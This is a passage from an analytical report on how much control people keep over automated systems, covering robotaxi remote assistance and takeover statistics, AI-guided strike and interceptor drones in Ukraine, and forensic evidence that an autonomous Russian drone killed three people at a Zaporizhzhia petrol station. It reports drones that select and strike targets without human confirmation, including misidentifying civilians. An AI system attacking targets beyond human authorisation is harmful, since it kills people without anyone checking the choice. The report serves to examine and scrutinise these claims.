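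Network delay matters much less for advice than for remote driving, because an agent giving advice takes several seconds to read the scene and reply. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats the difference as a safety risk. The extra tenth of a second would be a risk in remote driving, but for advice the quality of the answer seems a more serious concern.

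On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a prompt to a remote agent to check whether the other vehicle was a school bus with active signals. NTSB investigators found that the agent, who was in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also drove past, and nobody was hurt. The agent was in the United States, so neither distance nor foreign staffing explains the mistake.

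Waymo can truthfully say that its software controlled the steering and brakes throughout, but the agent made the decision that mattered, whether the car had to wait. The assurance that a car will reject bad advice is weakest in these cases, because the car requests help when its software is uncertain about the scene. Although the agent's formal role was only to advise, the agent had more influence over the outcome than many people who are formally in charge.

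Stopping safely can also require judgement. In October 2023 a taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then pulled over as designed, dragging her about six metres because she was underneath. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica stayed in its lane while a remote agent called the emergency services, and the agent later directed it to the kerb. This was better because a person had a chance to find out what had happened before the car pulled over. However, Waymo says in its letter that its cars should pull over after a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed it.

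### Where the taxis stand in late 2026

Waymo's service is much larger. It operated in 15 American metropolitan areas by October 2026 (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It has a fleet of 4,000 cars and aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The company still expands area by area, but quickly. In one week of October it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five regions (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California it completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

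Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than one million miles without a monitor aboard by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Waymo was already driving more than four million miles a week in February, so Tesla's total equalled less than two days of Waymo's driving. On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla's taxis run without a monitor, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026). All seven are in Texas or Florida. *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (界面新闻, 2026) counts eight cities and includes California, presumably because it adds a service there that still has an employee in the car.

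Tesla also hopes to sell the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to private customers before the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that buyers would not be able to use it. Tesla's software for private owners still requires a driver who can take over, and the Cybercab has no controls for doing so. If Tesla does put such cars into private use, its customers will go from supervised to full autonomy in one step.

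### Miles between takeovers

California has long required companies testing automated cars to report how often the software disengaged or the driver took over because the technology failed or safety required it. The number of test miles per reported event is a convenient measure, and reporters have often used it to rank companies.

In the filings for 2022, Cruise reported nine takeovers in about 863,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, or one every 96,000 miles. Waymo reported about one every 17,000 miles. On this measure, Cruise was more than five times better. Less than a year after that period ended, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits following the San Francisco accident, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service. Waymo now runs the largest driverless taxi service in the country.

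The first problem is that each company decides whether safety required a takeover of its own car, sometimes by replaying the event in a simulator to see what would have happened otherwise. Apple's filing for 2018 works out to about one mile between takeovers. From July of that year, Apple counted only the takeovers it judged important, and by that count its cars went about 2,000 miles between them. Apple's software may have improved in that time, but not enough to explain the difference.

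For years Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California, even though thousands of its customers used Full Self-Driving there, because it classed the software as driver assistance. These reports also exclude rides on commercial driverless services, which carry the most people.

The choice of roads has a similar effect. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles in a city centre and every 20,000 on a motorway. A company that does 80% of its testing in the city will report about 1,200 miles between takeovers. If it moves most of its testing to the motorway and leaves 10% in the city, the figure rises to about 6,900 with the same software. A company that tests on hard streets in order to learn from them will look worse than one that avoids them. (A driver who has stopped paying attention also takes over less often, which improves the figure.)

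Takeover counts are still useful within one company if the definition of a takeover, the roads and the instructions to drivers stay the same from month to month. To compare two companies, an outsider would need to know all three for each company, and the totals don't include that information.

### Requests per mile and cars per worker

Driverless taxis have no driver takeovers to count, so the nearest equivalent is how often a car asks for remote help. In November 2023, after The New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, Cruise told CNBC that a car started a remote session every four to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote that cars were receiving remote assistance for 2% to 4% of their driving time, and that they resolved many sessions themselves before anyone looked.

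These figures are roughly consistent. At an average of 12 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 minutes to cover four and a half miles, and 3% of that is 40 seconds. Cruise's cars requested help about three times an hour, so they were still some way from managing by themselves, although nobody was steering them remotely all day.

None of the seven companies would give Markey the equivalent figure for 2026. Waymo called it a trade secret and said that the rate per mile had fallen materially. It also argued that the number of requests is not a good measure of its software, since the car resolves the vast majority before an agent replies. That objection is fair, but Waymo also withheld a figure that would meet it, which Markey had requested: the proportion of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's plan.

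Waymo did reveal that it has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The letter that gives both numbers describes their ratio as confidential. The ratio is well above Rio Tinto's 25 trucks per controller, but it somewhat overstates the load on each agent, because some cars are always parked or charging.

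The ratio also roughly limits how often agents can help. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 an hour. If each request took 40 seconds, as the Cruise figures suggest, 70 agents working nonstop could answer 6,300 an hour, or about one for every four miles driven. Agents take breaks and requests come in bursts, so the true rate must be lower, and it may be far lower. But the staffing figures alone don't prove that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did.

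The number of cars per worker depends heavily on which workers are counted. The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations staff per car, while Cruise reported one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The figures differ by a factor of more than twenty, but both could be right because the first covers a much wider group of employees.

The average number of cars per agent also doesn't show what happens when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark over a large area. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some sent a request for confirmation first. The requests arrived faster than agents could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that power-cut malfunctions and traffic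 jams on 4 July led to public scrutiny of driverless cars in the city. A regulator should therefore ask about waiting times on the worst day as well as the average number of cars per agent.

### People behind an autonomous service

In most of the earlier cases, people had less control than their titles suggested. With taxis it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much people do, because companies have a commercial reason to play it down. In March 2026 Tesla told Markey that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, but for the first months of that period every car carried a human monitor. As late as August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the monitors appeared to have only just been completely removed.

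A monitor who never acts does not make the software less capable, and remote advice every few miles would not mean that people were driving. But a safety record reflects the remote support as well as the software. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Remote staff were available throughout those miles, so the result is good evidence that the cars are safe with that support and weaker evidence about how safe they would be with less. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars at its present ratio of agents to cars, it will need about 470 agents on duty. It expects to need fewer per mile as the software improves, but the record so far doesn't show how many fewer would be safe.

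Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, and his office has announced a planned bill with standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, the delay on their links, and reporting. The reporting rules would probably add the most if they defined a session the same way for every company and required separate figures for requests that the car resolved, answers that it followed, and answers that it rejected. They should also require rates per trip, not just per mile, because Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

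## Jamming and strike drones in Ukraine

Strike drones over the front in Ukraine often can't stop and wait for remote help with an ambiguous situation, as a driverless taxi can, because jammers cut their links to their pilots and their batteries run down. Since 2022 both armies have therefore moved more of the pilot's job into software on board. They have also connected drones to their pilots with long cables, which protect the link and reduce the need for that software.

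| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | When the choice becomes irreversible | What the pilot can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flown by radio | The pilot | At impact | Live video, often poor |
| Hand-flown, link jammed | The pilot, but the attack usually fails | When the link drops | Little or nothing |
| Target locked, software steers | The pilot | When the link drops after the lock, or at impact | Live video until the link drops |
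| Software proposes targets | The pilot, from objects the software has marked | When the link drops after the lock, or at impact | Live video with marks, some around objects she can't make out |
| Drone searches an area | A person chooses the area, and software chooses the object | When the drone starts searching out of contact | Possibly nothing |
| Hand-flown by fibre-optic cable | The pilot | At impact, unless the cable breaks first | Clear live video |

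All of these arrangements remain in use, sometimes in the same unit.

### Hand-flown drones and jamming

In March 2022 Fortune (2022) described small loitering munitions, which stay in the air until an operator picks a target and then dive into it. Campaigners already feared that they were the first "killer robots". The front came to be dominated by cruder first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target by hand while watching the picture from the nose camera. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026) dates these drones to 2023, when the army was short of artillery shells, and says Ukrainian industry can now make more than 8 million a year.

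The pilot had full authority over such a drone but often couldn't hit the target with it. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. Frontline operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even very skilled pilots succeed only 30 to 50% of the time. Signals can lag by two or three seconds, long enough for a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour to travel 33 to 50 metres. Hills and buildings block the radio link, and Ukraine's own jammers disrupt Ukrainian drones as well as Russian ones.

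A jammer floods the frequencies a drone uses with noise, so that commands no longer get through. This usually ends an attack by a hand-flown drone. Like the Reaper's weapon release, a hand-flown drone fails comparatively safely, although an armed drone that comes down out of control can still do harm. But the unit that launched it has wasted a drone, so both armies had good reason to look for a way around jamming.

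Some drone makers first automated the flying but not the choice of target. CSIS describes a cruise mode that holds a drone's height, speed and direction while its signal is jammed, after which the pilot can resume control.

### A target locked by the pilot

With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone toward the target and marks it on the screen, and software flies the drone the rest of the way. CSIS watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. The pilot found a moving lorry in a magnified part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the lorry and the software took over. One algorithm followed the lorry from frame to frame and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept refining the lorry's outline.

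Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes much the same sequence in a Ukrainian drone's video feed, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The link drops several times. At 56 seconds, a message shows that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. By 62 seconds, the drone has locked on and the word "Aim" has changed to "Attacking". The pilot spent about six seconds at the prompt but may have been studying the target for longer.

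In one widely used system, according to CSIS, the pilot can still adjust the drone's path slightly after it locks onto a target, as long as the link holds. If the link fails, the attack goes ahead. The point at which the pilot's choice becomes irreversible therefore depends largely on where the enemy has put a jammer, and the pilot may not know that point has passed until the video feed cuts out.

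That moment can come well before impact. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that drones fly the last few hundred metres by themselves. At 100 kilometres an hour, 300 metres takes 11 seconds. ZIR, another Ukrainian maker, says its software can lock on from a kilometre away, or 36 seconds at the same speed. In that time a soldier can surrender or a civilian car can pull up, and a pilot who has lost the link cannot stop the drone.

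The software may also lose track of the target the pilot chose. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) mentions footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

### Hit rates, and what they leave out

CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, a unit needs on average five to ten drones per hit without the guidance and fewer than one and a half with it. This fits CSIS's finding that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

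The two findings support each other less than they seem to, because both come from interviews, many of them with companies that sell the software. CSIS did not report a trial in which similar drones attacked similar targets with and without guidance. The success rate also depends on which drones are counted. If half of a unit's drones crash or lose their link before the pilot can lock a target, and 75% of the rest hit, a company could accurately advertise a 75% success rate even though only 37.5% of all the unit's drones hit.

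Soldiers' early results were much worse than 75%. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Ukrainian units began using guided drones on a large scale in March 2024 and had mostly lost interest by June. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone software company Twist Robotics, blamed a competitor that sold cheap kits without training anyone to use them. His company has an interest in that explanation, and soldiers also described failures in the software itself. Heorhii Volkov, a drone commander in the Khartiia brigade, said that trees confused the software, that it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle, and that it was most useful when the target was already on fire.

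The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the fighting, concluded in June 2025 that neither army was using AI drones at scale. It quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw" and said FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres, half the distance ZIR claimed. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, only about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it made that year.

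### What changed in 2026

The 2025 assessments of how widely AI targeting is used are now out of date. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI targeting spread widely on short-range drones in 2025 and on medium-range drones in 2026. From spring 2026, the medium-range drones were striking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front, in attacks Ukrainians call "middle strikes".

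Ukraine's strike drones include the Hornet, which has an estimated price of €5,000 or less, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. A source quoted by Janes, the defence publisher, said that most Ukrainian Hornet strikes have used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet is made by an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The company has traded under several names, including Project Eagle and Swift Beat, and also makes a small strike drone called the Bumblebee and an interceptor called Merops.

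The Bumblebee's maker claims a direct-hit rate of more than 70% with terminal guidance, according to a sales pamphlet described by DroneXL (2026). The drones had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but that figure doesn't show how often they hit. A New York Times Magazine article reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes one attack on a warehouse that human-piloted drones had missed. The Bumblebee's software kept the drone's sensors on the building and corrected its heading and speed, and the drone hit an outside wall. Another drone filmed the explosion, but nobody could tell whether the strike had harmed any soldiers.

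The 2025 sceptics were right that target recognition was unreliable, and to some extent it still is. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, from April 2026, an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot, adding, "Our training models are not good right now." Following a target that someone has already marked is easier than finding one, so terminal guidance could spread quickly while the search software was still poor.

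### Software that proposes targets

Recognition software changes which targets the pilot chooses from. According to the Bumblebee pamphlet, the drone highlights soldiers, bunkers and vehicles before the pilot notices them. In Мартищенко's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a soldier was delighted that the AI sees a target from a kilometre away and puts a square on it, when the pilot may not even see it.

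The pilot who accepts that square still formally selects the target. But if she can't see what is inside it, she is approving an identification by the software that she can't check. Flying closer would give her a better look, but it may also take the drone into the jamming that the software was meant to overcome. Pilots therefore have a reason to lock on early, when the picture is worst. This problem differs from automation bias, because even an alert and sceptical pilot can't read a vehicle's markings from a few pixels.

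She may still have information that the software lacks. A scout may have reported armoured vehicles on that road an hour earlier, or her commander may have told her that no friendly unit is within ten kilometres. Approving a blurred square can be reasonable with that information, but her approval adds little without it. An investigator could not tell from the record of her approval alone whether she had it.

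The software can also help the pilot. CSIS reports that it can identify decoys and camouflaged vehicles that fool the human eye, and it doesn't get tired. A pilot who can see the object clearly and also has the software's assessment is probably better informed than one without the software.

### Drones that search an area

In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist observed Russia using a group of six drones with different-coloured wings, apparently so that they could recognise each other. The Institute for the Study of War relayed reports that these drones detect, classify and select targets themselves, that no operator authorises the strike, and that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day. The institute said it was unclear how effective and autonomous the drones were.

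Ukraine's defence ministry has described something similar for its middle strikes. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map. The onboard computer then takes over navigation and targeting. It locates the drone by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, and it looks for military equipment. When it recognises a valid target, it automatically marks it and steers the drone into a dive. In the reported account, the ministry does not say whether the operator confirms the target at any point.

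This is hard to reconcile with what a dozen or more developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press two months earlier, that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. They meant a single weapon that navigates, detects, selects and strikes with no pilot, whereas an operator flies the first leg of a middle strike. But if no one confirms the target afterwards, the operator has chosen only an area on a map, and the software has selected the target, which is the function that matters most to the people in that area. A developer known as Walrus differed from most of the others, saying that both sides already had the capability but were not using it widely.

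Makers' announcements are a poor guide to how autonomous a drone is. In May 2025 the start-up Strategy Force Solutions said that its "mothership" drone had carried two smaller attack drones on their first autonomous combat missions. UNITED24 Media repeated the company's claim that the smaller drones find and strike targets by themselves, but the Institute for the Study of War treated the system as still being tested. Accounts of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, also differ. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that AI found and struck the aircraft when drones lost their signal. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian technology group Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that the AI mainly stabilised the drones and helped their operators, and made no decisions about targets.

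How dangerous a searching drone is depends heavily on where someone sends it. Suppose its software recognises 80% of military vehicles and mistakes 5% of civilian ones for military. On a supply road where 60 of 100 vehicles are military, it will correctly mark 48 as targets and wrongly mark two civilian vehicles, so 4% of its targets are mistakes. Near a town where only five of 100 vehicles are military, the same software will mark four correctly and nearly five wrongly, so more than half of its targets are mistakes.

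The kind of advance control that Boardman and McNeish allow therefore depends on knowing what traffic uses the road, and it weakens if the drone drifts off course or civilians have started using the road since the last reconnaissance flight. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had chosen its own target, according to an analysis of its wreckage.

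Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to disrupt drones' recognition software, so software that worked last month may not work now. An operator who never sees the drone's final picture has little chance of noticing the change.

### Interceptors

Full autonomy may spread first among drones that hunt other drones. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, long-range drones that explode on impact. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) reports that Ukraine began deploying human-piloted interceptors in August 2025 and has since been introducing AI-driven ones, which had destroyed dozens of Russian drones by June 2026.

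That number is small compared with the one in the headline of Militarnyi's *9 out of 10 Shaheds Shot Down in Ukraine Attributed to Interceptors*, which credits interceptors backed by Schmidt. Both could be true if most of those interceptors still depended heavily on a pilot, or if the nine-tenths refers only to certain shoot-downs. Either way, the larger figure is little evidence of how many interceptions took place without a person.

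The case for autonomy is stronger for interceptor drones than for strikes on the ground. Two aircraft closing on each other leave very little time to correct a mistake, and a Shahed has nobody aboard. Under the Patriot calculation, a mistaken interception usually means losing a cheap drone, while a missed one may mean the destruction of an apartment block. The case is weaker if the interceptor can't reliably tell a Shahed from a crewed aircraft, or if falling wreckage hits people below.

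Autonomous interceptors also need fewer people. Euromaidan Press notes that an army could launch 700 of them far more easily than coordinate 700 pilots. The Fourth Law plans to build sentry drones that would sit in front of a trench, watch the sky and take off by themselves when an enemy FPV drone approached. Few people would object to a machine that shoots down a drone aimed at them. But the tracking and recognition software in interceptors has much in common with that in strike drones, and one company already makes both, so success against Shaheds will probably make it easier to trust similar software in a strike drone over a road.

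### Protecting the link instead

Both armies found a way around jamming that did not depend on autonomy or require them to wait for the software to mature. They revived an old idea and flew drones controlled through optical fibre. As it flies, the drone unwinds a thin glass thread that carries commands and video. No radio signal passes between drone and pilot, so there is nothing to jam. The pilot gets a sharp picture and keeps full control until impact.

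Russia adopted these drones widely in 2024 and used them to help retake most of the ground Ukraine had captured in Russia's Kursk region. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian developers were probably trying to gain an advantage without waiting for machine vision. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that the cable had turned out "far more effective than AI-based targeting".

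Ukraine followed with its own fibre-optic drones. According to defence ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026), the ministry's procurement agency supplied 374,000 of them in 2025 and more than 92% of that number in under four months of 2026. Average monthly deliveries rose from about 31,000 to at least 86,000. So for at least two years, the most successful answer to jamming on either side left the human pilot in direct control.

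Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that a spool of optical fibre weighs more than a kilogram, which unbalances the drone and leaves less room for explosives or batteries. Most Ukrainian crews could reach 15 to 25 kilometres, and the fibre can snag or break on the way. Manufacturers were winding it on homemade machines, and a single kink ruins a spool. One crew drove out under fire several times to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. In January 2026 an officer estimated that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15% of all drones along the front.

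Cost may matter more than any of these. According to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* (2026), a kilometre of standard fibre in China rose from $2.33 to $5.83 in the year to January 2026. Russia and Ukraine together probably use 50 to 60 million kilometres a year, and new AI data centres also need enormous amounts. Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian soldier quoted in 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026), said a 50-kilometre spool that used to cost $300 now easily costs $2,500. This is one buyer's experience, and the rise is steeper than the two to six times that the ministry reports for fibre.

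Guidance software is cheap. The Fourth Law told CSIS its module costs $50 to $100, and an official at Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, estimated $150 per drone for simple AI targeting. Using a long spool of fibre to keep a pilot in direct control to the end would have cost a unit perhaps $150 to $250 more than AI guidance at the old fibre price, and would cost well over $2,000 more at Zhluktenko's new price. Roy Gardiner, an analyst who supports Ukraine's defence industry, expects scarce fibre to speed up the move to at least partial autonomy.

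He also mentions that Ukraine has kept pilots in control of some attack drones by fitting them with Starlink satellite terminals, whose signals he considers impractical for Russia to jam. A terminal now costs less than the longest spools of optical fibre. An army facing jamming can therefore either protect the link or do without it. It chooses partly on price, and data centre construction on other continents has helped to change the prices.

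### Too few pilots, and recordings of the ones there are

A perfect link would still need a pilot at the end of it. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and Russia's Rubicon drone centre has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority. A fibre-optic pilot can't be further from the target than the length of the thread. With more autonomy, Walrus said, one operator could control strikes on several targets at once. (A person with a good internet connection can also fly a Bumblebee from almost anywhere, according to the maker, so autonomy isn't the only way to move pilots out of danger.)

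Autonomy also lets more people operate drones. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. Drone schools still teach both, but an army in a hurry will be tempted to send out operators who have taken only the short course. Those operators couldn't take over from the software even over a perfect link. Bainbridge had the same worry about the successors of skilled manual operators, who never acquire the manual skills themselves.

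The pilots who do have those skills are teaching the software, mostly without doing anything extra. Their drones send back video, and the defence ministry stores a great deal of it. CSIS describes how a ministry team called Avengers turns it into recognition software:

1. Volunteers, companies and ministry staff label what each picture shows, following common rules.
2. The team adds the labelled pictures to a large military dataset and keeps separate examples for testing, such as a tank under a net or hidden in bushes.
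3. Approved manufacturers select footage that resembles what their own drones will see and train small models on it inside a protected system.
4. The model runs on the drone, and developers retrain it as the enemy changes its camouflage.

Every sortie that a pilot flies and films can therefore make her a little easier to replace. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, says his model learns from every mission and that its next version will match the best pilots. He also told Euromaidan Press that the model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure is the software's confidence in its identifications, which can differ from how often they are correct.

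Video from human pilots is incomplete training data for a drone working alone. Pilots film what they have found, so a tank that everyone overlooked is unlikely to be labelled in the dataset. They also reject many possible targets for reasons the video doesn't show, such as a radio message, a feeling that the vehicle is parked oddly, or a civilian seen ten minutes earlier. A model trained to recognise tanks learns little about when a pilot would have left one alone. If autonomous drones replace most human pilots, there will also be fewer new human judgements to train on, although simulation can fill some of the gap.

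### Whether people still decide

Ukrainian officials told CSIS that people make the decision to attack and will continue to, even as the army automates everything else it usefully can. In 2024 and early 2025 this was largely true, if only because the software could do little until a pilot locked onto a target. The claim became harder to assess once the ministry described middle-strike drones that recognise and lock onto targets themselves. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, was less cautious than some other officials in May 2025, when he announced a drone system that could find and strike targets autonomously.

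Most developers expect drones to become more autonomous. The Fourth Law's road map starts with terminal guidance, moves on to automatic bombing and targeting, and ends with drones that take off, attack and land in radio silence. Its chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the BBC that a soldier will only need to press a button in an app. One of the company's developers told WhoWhatWhy that drones will "take off and do the job on their own". These developers are selling the product, so the dates they give deserve little trust, but the first stage, terminal guidance, is already in mass use.

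Their argument also has some force. An exhausted pilot with a blurred, delayed picture is a weak safeguard, and a country fighting a larger invader can't easily justify sending people to do what a machine could. But this doesn't show that software attacks the wrong people less often than such a pilot. Nor do the hit rates that makers and officials quote, which measure how often a drone reaches its target, not how often the target was a mistake.

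Critics think human control has already weakened. A New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald warned that Ukrainian companies were making human judgement about targeting and firing "increasingly tangential". On this view, anyone waiting for a fully autonomous machine will miss the change, because software can take over each function separately while officials truthfully deny having built a killer robot. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian report from September, states that the technology cannot yet fully replace the operator. This is compatible with the critics' view, since a drone may still need an operator for the launch and the flight out even if the operator doesn't choose what it hits.

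The two sides differ mainly over what counts as choosing a target. The operator of a hand-flown or fibre-optic drone picks out an object and steers the drone into it. With terminal guidance, the operator marks an object and accepts that the attack may no longer be stoppable. If sending a drone to search a square on a map also counts, people still decide on every strike, including strikes on things none of them has seen. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, so Ukrainian law did not settle which of these meanings an official had in mind.

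## The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026: evidence from wreckage

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded at or beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three people. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided it without a pilot. The evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, which had wreckage, radio monitoring and files from an onboard computer but no access to the launch crew, whereas most accounts of Ukraine's own searching drones come from the people who make and fly them.

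prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* gave an early toll of two dead and nine injured, among them an eight-year-old boy. The dead were eventually a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Reports disagree about the time of the strike. prm.ua puts it in the afternoon, but the regional governor spoke of a morning attack, according to Головне в Україні's *До двох зросла кількість загиблих* (2026). Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning, according to UNN's *росіяни від ранку атакують АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). An investigator who wants to match a radio recording or a piece of wreckage to these three deaths has to know which strike was which.

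### Who examined the wreckage

According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, the findings come from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who examined the remains of the fatal drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. Some of the others had failed to explode and were largely intact. Officials showed the newspaper's reporters two wrecks, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

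Two intact drones are only a rough guide to a third, because Molniyas vary. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (May 2026) traces the Molniya to civilian engineers and volunteers working at "garage" level. The state later paid to mass-produce their design. Russian developers routinely adapt a proven drone to new roles with small changes to its airframe and software. If half the Molniyas launched that day had carried a radio link, two wrecks picked at random would both lack one about a quarter of the time. Officials also chose what to show, so these two were not a random sample.

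Ukraine has an interest in the story because it wants to keep Western electronics out of Russian weapons, and an American computer in a drone that killed a student helps make that case. But Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, as its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said, so it gains little from public horror at such weapons in general. Its specialists also need to understand the drone correctly to stop the next one. Ukraine therefore seems unlikely to have invented the evidence, and more likely to have interpreted it too confidently.

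### The computer

Inside the drones, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is meant for robots and computer vision. Nvidia confirmed the identification from the newspaper's photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The company denied selling the modules in Russia, but said resellers offer them widely and that it can't track each one. Its confirmation is useful because it comes from outside Ukraine, but it covers only the hardware, because Nvidia could not tell from a photograph what software the module had run.

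The computer shows that the drone could analyse its camera's pictures on board. It might have done this to navigate, to follow a target that a pilot had marked, or to choose a target, and the computer alone doesn't establish which. Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson in a Russian Shahed, but UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* says only that it is "believed" to enable target recognition. Another Shahed carried both an AI module and a direct radio control system, according to dev.ua's *A 'Shahed' with a camera, a direct radio control system*, so a drone with a capable computer can still have a pilot.

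### The missing control link

The Molniyas had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The lack of antennas is better evidence of autonomy than the computer, because a crew can't steer a drone that has no way to receive commands.

Ukrainian specialists had seen this arrangement before. On 1 July, five days before the petrol station strike, InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) reported that a Molniya had attacked a Ukrainian site with only a camera and a computer on board. The account came from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert known as "Flash" who was then advising the defence minister. On 3 July he wrote that Russia had begun using the autonomous version en masse in Zaporizhzhia, according to Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026). He warned residents that a drone detector "no longer saves you", because detectors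 work by picking up a drone's transmissions. Ukrainian units had shot down some of the new Molniyas in late June and said that Russia typically launched up to ten of them at various times of day, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). These finds make it much more plausible that such a drone was over the city on 6 July, but they can't identify the one that killed three people.

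An older Russian drone, the V2U, shows why the communications link matters. Early examples carried a modem for the mobile phone network, so a person might have been supervising them. Beskrestnov later reported at least three without a modem, according to Межа's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, based on the missing communications parts, the onboard computer and the drones' behaviour in combat. Because CSIS relied on Ukrainian technical analysis, its study is not an independent check on the Ukrainian method.

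An antenna may be little more than a short wire, and an explosion can destroy it. A missing antenna would therefore mean less in the fragments of the fatal drone than in an intact wreck, and examiners should also look for the receiver, its connector and its wiring. They also need to rule out optical fibre, though the spool and its electronics would be hard to miss in an intact drone. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions a spool.

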